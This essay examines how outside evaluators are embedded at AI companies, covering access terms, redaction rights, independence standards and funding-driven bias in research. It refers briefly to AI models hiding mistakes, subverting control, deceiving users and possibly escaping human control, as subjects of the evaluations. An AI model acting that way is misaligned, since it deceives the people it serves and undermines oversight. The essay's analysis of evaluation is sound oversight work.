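Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only shortly before its release. At the start of September, for example, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 after ten business days of access. Anthropic supplied most of METR's other evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. A model can also do damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which these tests don't assess.

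In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made supportive statements. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord's promise, as Anthropic describes it, is looser than Altman's, and the difference became important in November.

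### Why closer access makes independence harder

Suppose an evaluator spends four months in a company's office, alongside the engineers who built its coding agent, studying whether the agent hides mistakes. Her notes are on a company laptop and her best evidence is an internal document. The more she sees inside the company, the more of her evidence belongs to the organisation she is judging. If she had found the same problem by testing the public version from her own office, she would own the evidence and could publish it.

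An embedded evaluator also has more to lose, because she has spent months learning one company's systems and can't use most of that knowledge anywhere else. Being invited back therefore matters a lot to her. Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the government, so a plant operator who dislikes an inspector can't get rid of them by declining to renew an agreement.

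Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside groups have valuable work to do but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. An AI evaluator often has to invent the rule used to check a claim, whereas an accountant can use one that readers already know. Redaction therefore matters, because if a company removes the evidence, outsiders can't argue about whether the evaluator reasoned well.

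### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, issued its own standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, before the pledges. It sets minimum conditions for any outside evaluation, embedded or not. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, and notes that METR staff contributed to it.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, including a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. It requires that the company being tested "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly disclose any relevant conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor holds shares in the evaluator.

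For conflicts of interest, this standard mainly requires disclosure. An evaluator who has a conflict can comply by reporting it, and readers decide how much it matters. That is reasonable in a field too small for strict recusal, but it depends heavily on the checklist asking the right questions.

The standard also uses disclosure to support editorial freedom. An evaluator can truthfully say that it controls its own report even if the company has the right to remove the evidence, so readers need to know the exact terms. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. METR used the standard for its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has also adopted it.

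### The open letter's five conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, asks for considerably more. Its more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluators, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Miles Brundage of AVERI. The evaluators stand to gain work from embedding, but this doesn't discredit the letter, since several of its conditions would restrict them as well as companies.

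Its first condition is independence. AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest. An ordinary fee would still be acceptable, so METR's refusal of payment and Apollo Research's market-rate fees could both comply.

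The letter also recommends that each company embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would help most when the evidence is ambiguous. If two evaluators see the same confidential records and reach opposite conclusions, readers learn something they could not have learned from either report alone.

On transparency, the letter asks companies to keep confidentiality agreements narrow and to let evaluators speak directly to the companies' boards. It also asks that evaluators be able to publish findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. A company could remove material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit prevents a company from blocking publication through endless rounds of review. Intellectual property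 is the broadest of the grounds for redaction, because it could cover almost any detail of how a company trains its models.

The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits brought to punish an evaluator. It also calls for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will survive an unflattering report. The letter doesn't specify how to arrange that funding. For instance, a company could pay the full value of a contract into an account it can't withdraw from, or a central body could assign and pay the evaluators, as in Gujarat.

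Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The letter makes exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The table compares the arrangements that the two companies announced between September and November 2026. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

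| Company and evaluator | Work | Payment | Who publishes | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by a team of six | None; Anthropic supplies access and model use | METR, with no company veto | Any non-public information, though METR may say so |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays | – | – |
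| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models subvert control, studied by a team of six for four months | – | Apollo Research, in two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment planned | None; OpenAI supplies access and model use | METR | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, reviewed over six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
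| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Goodfire | Confidential information |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what the letter asks for. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company gave them hardware and a workspace. These terms match the letter's fifth condition nearly word for word. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments.

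Accenture is harder to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages $200 million a year each, almost three times the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic sees this as useful experience, but if much of that work involved installing Anthropic's models, it would breach the letter's ban on other significant business. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

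OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, give much narrower access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

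Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would presumably make employees who are worried about management hesitate to contact the team. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

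OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This verdict seems fair. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

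The narrow access matters more for some tasks than for others. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. That may be enough to tell whether the run went wrong. But narrow access is a poor way to find problems that nobody suspects, because an evaluator can't request a document without knowing it exists. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a good safeguard against refusals but doesn't help with documents that Transluce didn't know to request.

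Goodfire's role looks different from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the role resembles contract work. Such work is legitimate, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent audit.

### How companies approve the evidence

METR's terms have changed a lot within a single year, and not in a straight line:

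| Publication in 2026 | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withhold its own non-public information or leave the project; no right to approve the public report |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Review and edit METR's draft, which METR then signed off |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, 20 October | Veto publication or redact any part |
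| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, 5 November | Redact any non-public information; METR could disclose this |

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, and METR wrote the public report without the rest. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

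This process left METR in control of its conclusions, but it had two weaknesses. First, a company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading an alarming private report, readers would have seen the same four names. Second, METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some interesting supporting details without telling readers. METR acknowledged that it had sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its findings. Most editors would cut such claims, but readers might well have wanted the comparisons.

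A company's formal powers over a review don't always predict how much it intervenes. METR's staff wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes that didn't affect its conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic had no veto but redacted heavily.

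That later report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, and a serious concern for anyone worried about a race between companies. But the same reason would apply to nearly everything interesting about AI research, and it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest.

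METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right well, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows. It would help if a second evaluator, from another organisation, could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether it agreed with METR.

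Under OpenAI's agreements, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to that committee. This meets the letter's demand for a route to the board. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI and holds a large stake in it, so it can't replace an outside reader.

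Two of OpenAI's restrictions go beyond ordinary redaction. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceived its users and the released ones did not, it could tell the committee but not the public, even though Apollo Research considers internal use one of the main sources of danger. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had skipped a planned safety test, the team would need to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This rule protects the company from gossip. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency"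 rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws. But if a finding is about how the company makes decisions, there may be nothing to fix in 60 or 90 days, and the delay would only make the report look out of date.

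### Ending an arrangement

Transluce's unusually detailed announcement does not say whether either side can end the pilot early, and it lists no protection against lawsuits. The right to end a six-week pilot early may hardly matter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. OpenAI would not have to dismiss a critical evaluator, because it could let the pilot run out and not agree to the fuller assessment.

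The unpaid evaluators are in a better position here than the paid ones. If OpenAI ended its relationship with METR, METR would lose a subject of study but could still pay its staff. Charitable funding therefore satisfies half of the letter's fourth condition without the company's help. Only the company or a law can provide the other half, continued access after an unwelcome report.

A guaranteed minimum period of access, like the one suggested earlier for research contracts, would be a modest improvement, especially if either side had to announce an early exit. Allowing silent exits made sense in early 2026 as a way to persuade four companies to try something new. It is harder to justify now that the companies' leaders have publicly promised embedded evaluation.

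### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the evaluators' ties to the industry in November 2026, people involved in the Forum pointed to AEF-1 as an answer. Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December with a list of loopholes in the standard. Two days later, it is too soon to expect a considered reply, but some of the points can be answered from the standard's wording and the evaluators' own disclosures.

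The employment question is the clearest loophole. It asks only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who resigned last month or has a job offer in hand can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
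- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the question but overstates its consequences. AEF-1 separately requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a pending job offer is plainly relevant. METR did disclose the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman could link to them. The general rule worked there, though the checklist alone would have misled readers. The omission of Cunningham's recent job is a better example of harm from the loophole. Cunningham had left OpenAI accusing it of suppressing research, so any bias might have run against the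 company, but readers were entitled to weigh that too. A question about jobs, consulting and job talks in the past four years would fix this with almost no downside, because disclosing a tie doesn't remove anyone from the work.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under test but not by its competitors, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is now an assessor for OpenAI and in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, so the example is evidence of a gap in the rule, not of abuse. The open letter goes further than AEF-1 and says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator,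 but it doesn't specify how large a stake counts as owning. American heart specialists have a more precise rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

For relatives, the standard's specific questions cover only shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, so they don't cover the sister's shares in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case. The general duty to disclose would cover them if the evaluator saw them as a conflict, but people are bad at noticing their own conflicts. The objection is sound, though METR's outsider test seems a better remedy than a longer list of relatives.

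The objection about future access is the most serious, because better drafting can't remove it. An evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be gentle, even if the checklist is filled in correctly. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships influenced the Frontier Risk Report. But some evidence points the other way. In May, METR (2026) published a harsh review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. METR then published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

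So an evaluator can criticize a company without ending their relationship. But this example involves only one evaluator and one company, at a time when Anthropic had strong reasons to be seen welcoming scrutiny. Being seen to drop METR would also hurt a company's reputation more than dropping any other evaluator. A small, little-known group could lose its access without press coverage, and others in the field would still take note.

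Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that an evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without AEF-1 requiring anyone to disclose them. The complaint is fair, because evaluators commonly publish their donors' names, but most readers can't tell from a name what the donor invests in. For example, METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most readers wouldn't learn from that name that Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Large donors could state their holdings in AI companies as a condition of appearing on the list.

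### What European rules and the auditing literature ask

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, treats outside assessment as something to use where appropriate. In a report on its members' practices, it says such assessment can help to confirm safety claims, make methods more robust and add expertise. European rules give companies less choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have appropriate access, and the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as a qualified evaluator of the models that pose the greatest risks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report, which covers both evaluators' qualifications and their independence. It makes sense to consider the two together, because the people best qualified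 to judge a company's models have often worked there.

A 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing sets out four "assurance levels" based on the strength of the evidence, according to a summary by the security firm RockCyber. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. It finds that even the best current assessments lack the independent access to non-public information that is standard in established industries. By that measure, METR's desk at Anthropic is a real advance, and the heavy redactions limit what the public can check more than what METR can know.

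The largest change could come from the European Union's draft rules on its powers to evaluate models. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the change, the draft specifies that these include a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. These experts would have an employee's access without needing the company's invitation, so they would not have to worry that a harsh report would stop the company from inviting them back.

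## Influence that formal safeguards do not stop

An evaluator with the same access as an employee and a firm right to publish can still only answer questions that someone funds. A funder can also change what a field appears to have found, without interfering in any study, by giving some honest researchers more money than others. Preregistration, publication rights and firewalls protect individual studies, so they do little to prevent this kind of influence.

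### Honest studies, biased literature

Suppose ten research groups study whether chatbots harm their users' mental health, and each publishes ten studies. Five groups ask people about their mood after a week, and 20% of their studies find harm. The other five follow people for a year, and 60% of theirs do. Of the 100 studies, 40 find harm.

An AI company then pays the first five groups to triple their output. They publish 150 studies, of which 30 find harm, while the other five groups still publish 50, of which 30 find harm. The share of studies that find harm has fallen from 40% to 30%, although every study is honestly conducted, preregistered and published in full, and no researcher has changed their mind. If a philanthropist who worried about chatbots paid the other five groups to triple their output instead, the share would rise from 40% to 50%.

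A careful reviewer could spot the shift by sorting the studies by method, since each method still finds harm as often as before. But the reviewer would have to know that the choice of method affects the results, and by then the better-funded groups may have trained most of the reviewers.

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this happened with the anti-arrhythmic drugs mentioned earlier. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so it seemed plausible that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some patients' heartbeats worse. Lown's group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost much less.

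Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should assess such drugs. One speaker there called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths. Regular heartbeats gradually became the standard measure, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

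Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with the companies, so the money does not seem to have changed his views. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner count this as selection, because the companies only stopped paying for work they disliked, but a colleague with a similar contract could easily have seen it as a threat.

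### The model

Holman and Bruner also simulated the process to show that it can happen without money biasing scientists, even unconsciously. Each simulated community has 20 scientists, who choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, scientists test whichever option they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

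Each scientist's method has its own built-in error, so the drug might appear to succeed 49% of the time in one laboratory and 42% in another. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist. Productive scientists train more newcomers. If scientist k runs Eₖ trials a round, the chance that a newcomer copies k is:

Eₖ / (total trials run by all the existing scientists)

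In one version, the company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time. If a grant pays for another 100 trials a round for a scientist who ran 75, colleagues give that scientist's results more weight, and the scientist becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer.

Even small grants made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants had a stronger effect. The company had no effect when all the methods were free of error, because it had nobody to favour. Varied methods kept some communities from settling on the better option even without company money, so funding made an existing weakness worse.

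The most useful result is that an independent public agency made the bias worse when it funded the most productive scientists, because company money had helped to make them productive. The agency did much better when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real company knows in advance which scientists' methods will favour it. They built a model in which the company has to find out by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The company could still disrupt the consensus, and more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made disruption harder. But only funded scientists produce results in their model, which gives a sole funder more power than it would usually have.

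These simulations show that selection could bias a field without corrupting anyone, but they can't show how often it does.

### What companies pay researchers to study

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) reports that 19 of them found companies favouring research on things they could sell. Food companies, for example, tend to fund studies of single nutrients instead of whole diets, which helps them market products containing those nutrients as healthy. Seven studies used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields. The last ten covered researchers' views on whether industry should help set agendas, which were mixed and tended to vary with whether the researcher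 accepted industry money.

The 19 studies are good evidence of what companies pay for, but weaker evidence of what a field loses as a result. If a drinks company pays for ten extra studies of exercise and nobody drops a study of sugar, the public simply knows more about exercise. The harm comes when researchers are scarce, as in AI safety, where a grant that hires 20 people to work on one problem probably takes some of them away from another. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed universities' research agendas, and adds that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices.

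The closest recent evidence comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or work with the company's staff. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie anywhere. This is a problem for Holman and Bruner's remedy, because a funder can't ignore company-backed work without knowing which work that is.

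Only 21% of authors had industry ties, but authors with six or more of these articles almost always did. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who were already prominent.

Ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Misinformation articles received about half as many citations each as articles on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar totals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. They also define ties broadly, counting a paper written with a Microsoft employee in the same way as a grant from Meta.

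Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI safety. The field is small enough to make one manageable, and it should cover philanthropic funders as well as companies.

### Foundations and newsrooms

Some of the best evidence on how philanthropists influence the work they fund comes from journalism. *The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) drew on 40 interviews with journalists at American nonprofit news sites and staff at the foundations that fund them. Foundations did not push journalists to pursue or avoid particular topics, according to a summary by Nieman Lab (2020), but they often expected a newsroom to do something new with the money.

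The Lenfest Institute for Journalism gave grants to newsrooms that agreed to use two companies' tools for collecting readers' questions. The tools may well have been useful, but an editor with a free choice might have hired another reporter. A newsroom's firewall would not have stopped this influence, because the foundation never asked to see an article.

In *Foundation funding changes international reporting* (2019), Scott, Bunce and Wright studied international reporting paid for by foundations such as Gates, Ford and Rockefeller. They found that few foundations tried to influence editorial decisions, but journalists still came to understand and value their work differently. AI safety groups could change in the same way. A laboratory that wins three grants for testing models will hire people who are good at it, and they will naturally suggest more tests.

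Both studies rely heavily on interviews, and journalists have professional reasons to insist that nobody tells them what to write. Ferrucci and Nelson also note that foundations often invite applications for stories on specific subjects. A newsroom that applies only for grants it likes may never feel pressure over topics, even though the foundation chose which topics to fund.

### The paper nobody proposes

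Anticipatory self-censorship is harder to study than a veto because it leaves no record of a refusal. Suppose a researcher has ideas for five good papers, one of which would criticise a company in which the main donor has invested. The researcher proposes one of the other four, and the donor approves it. The donor's files show only a single, approved proposal. The researcher may also believe that the chosen idea was the best.

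Reviews of contracts and surveys about delayed publication only cover studies that somebody has at least planned, so they can't detect influence that keeps researchers from planning a study in the first place. Evidence of this influence mostly emerges by accident. One example came to light in 2017, during a dispute at New America, a think tank in Washington. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years.

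Barry Lynn, one of Google's most determined critics, ran New America's Open Markets programme, which campaigned against monopolies, including the large technology companies. In 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren planned to give a speech on monopolies at the think tank's annual conference. In an email that The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn said he had discouraged the plan because it might cause discomfort at a high level. Warren spoke at an Open Markets event instead, so the public lost little, but Lynn had moved the speech to avoid trouble, apparently without anyone asking him to.

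That event caused trouble anyway. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was due to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why he had not told the company about the event. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues and that warning an outside company was not normal practice. Slaughter wrote back, "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others".

In June 2017 Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. According to The New York Times, Schmidt told Slaughter he was displeased, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a time. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his programme would have to leave. New America dismissed him on 30 August, the day the newspaper published its story.

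Lynn said Google had made specific threats to withdraw its funding, according to Fortune (2017). In a statement published by New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She said Google had known the programme's views for years, and that the problem was Lynn's refusal to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. In an email that summer, she had told Lynn that his behaviour had troubled colleagues for over a year.

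The published emails don't prove that Google threatened anyone, but they make the two explanations hard to separate, because one of Slaughter's objections in 2016 was that Lynn was putting other people's funding at risk. At an organisation that depends on a donor, criticising the donor can count as bad behaviour towards colleagues.

Lynn was free to publish, so a guaranteed right to publish would not have saved his job. A newsroom-style firewall might have kept the fundraisers' questions away from him, but Slaughter was responsible for both the money and the research. The episode also affected people who had never written about Google. The Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a digest of the newspaper's report, describes staff wondering whether the think tank could be independent if it had to worry about offending donors.

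### Meta's 2020 election studies

The research on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election had nearly every safeguard an outside academic could ask for. Meta worked with a team led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the academics insisted from the start on publishing whatever they found.

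Meta paid for the studies of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election, but the academics took no money from the company. Tucker, one of the academics, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Velasco Rivera (2023), in *On-Platform Experimental Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 Election*, mentions more than a dozen preregistered designs. The academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and wording. They also hired their own publicists and refused to meet Meta's.

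Michael Wagner, a journalism professor acting as an outside observer, attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews with members of the two research teams and read the project's internal documents. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission". He also concluded that future collaborations should not copy the model, and explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

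One reason was that the academics never held the raw data on individual users, though they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta refused an academic team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

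Meta also limited what the academics could test. They could switch off an existing feature or show posts in chronological order, but Meta would not let them invent new features. However good their methods were, they could therefore learn whether removing part of Facebook reduced political hostility, but not whether a better design would.

The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed to this order, and there were innocent reasons for it. The experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal.

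The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's summary that changing people's feeds or removing reshared posts did not reduce polarisation or improve political knowledge. Many headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem, although at least 13 papers were still to come. A later one, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, also found that hiding political advertisements from users for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout. Wagner pointed out that polarisation is least likely to fall during an election campaign, so the timing may have hidden effects that a longer study would have found.

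Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the first papers added to evidence that its platforms "alone" did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing the statement before the papers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explains that such publicity is powerful because a company that has helped increase the number of favourable results can then promote them selectively, and each tactic strengthens the other.

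Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that the academics thought the project showed how useful such data could be, but that some of those involved warned against basing future work on independence by permission. Meta said the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

Meta's claim is largely fair for the content of each paper. Wagner saw the academics choose their own methods, sometimes against the advice of Meta's researchers, and some of the academics were long-standing critics of the company. The claim is not fair for the project as a whole, because Meta decided what data and experiments were available. Stroud and Tucker also drew their team from scholars connected with Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between academics and companies, and Wagner noted that one could see these scholars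 as already vetted by Meta.

Because the academics refused Meta's money, they relied on their own institutions' resources for research assistants and publicists, which Wagner thought researchers in many other countries could not do. A strict rule against company money can therefore limit the choice to researchers at rich universities.

### Why a funder may choose priorities

Money for research is limited, so someone has to set priorities. A charity for Parkinson's disease does not bias medicine by ignoring malaria. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022), which otherwise urges caution about company money, accepts that companies may fund an area of research if they respect academic freedom. Researchers also often agree with a funder before it funds them. Many people in AI safety thought advanced AI was dangerous long before anyone paid them to study it, so their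 agreement with a worried philanthropist is not evidence that they changed their opinions for money.

This argument is right about individuals. Holman and Bruner hope their model will let people discuss bias with industry scientists without insulting them. But a field of sincere people may still give an unbalanced picture. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares sponsorship to a megaphone, which amplifies some researchers' interests over others'.

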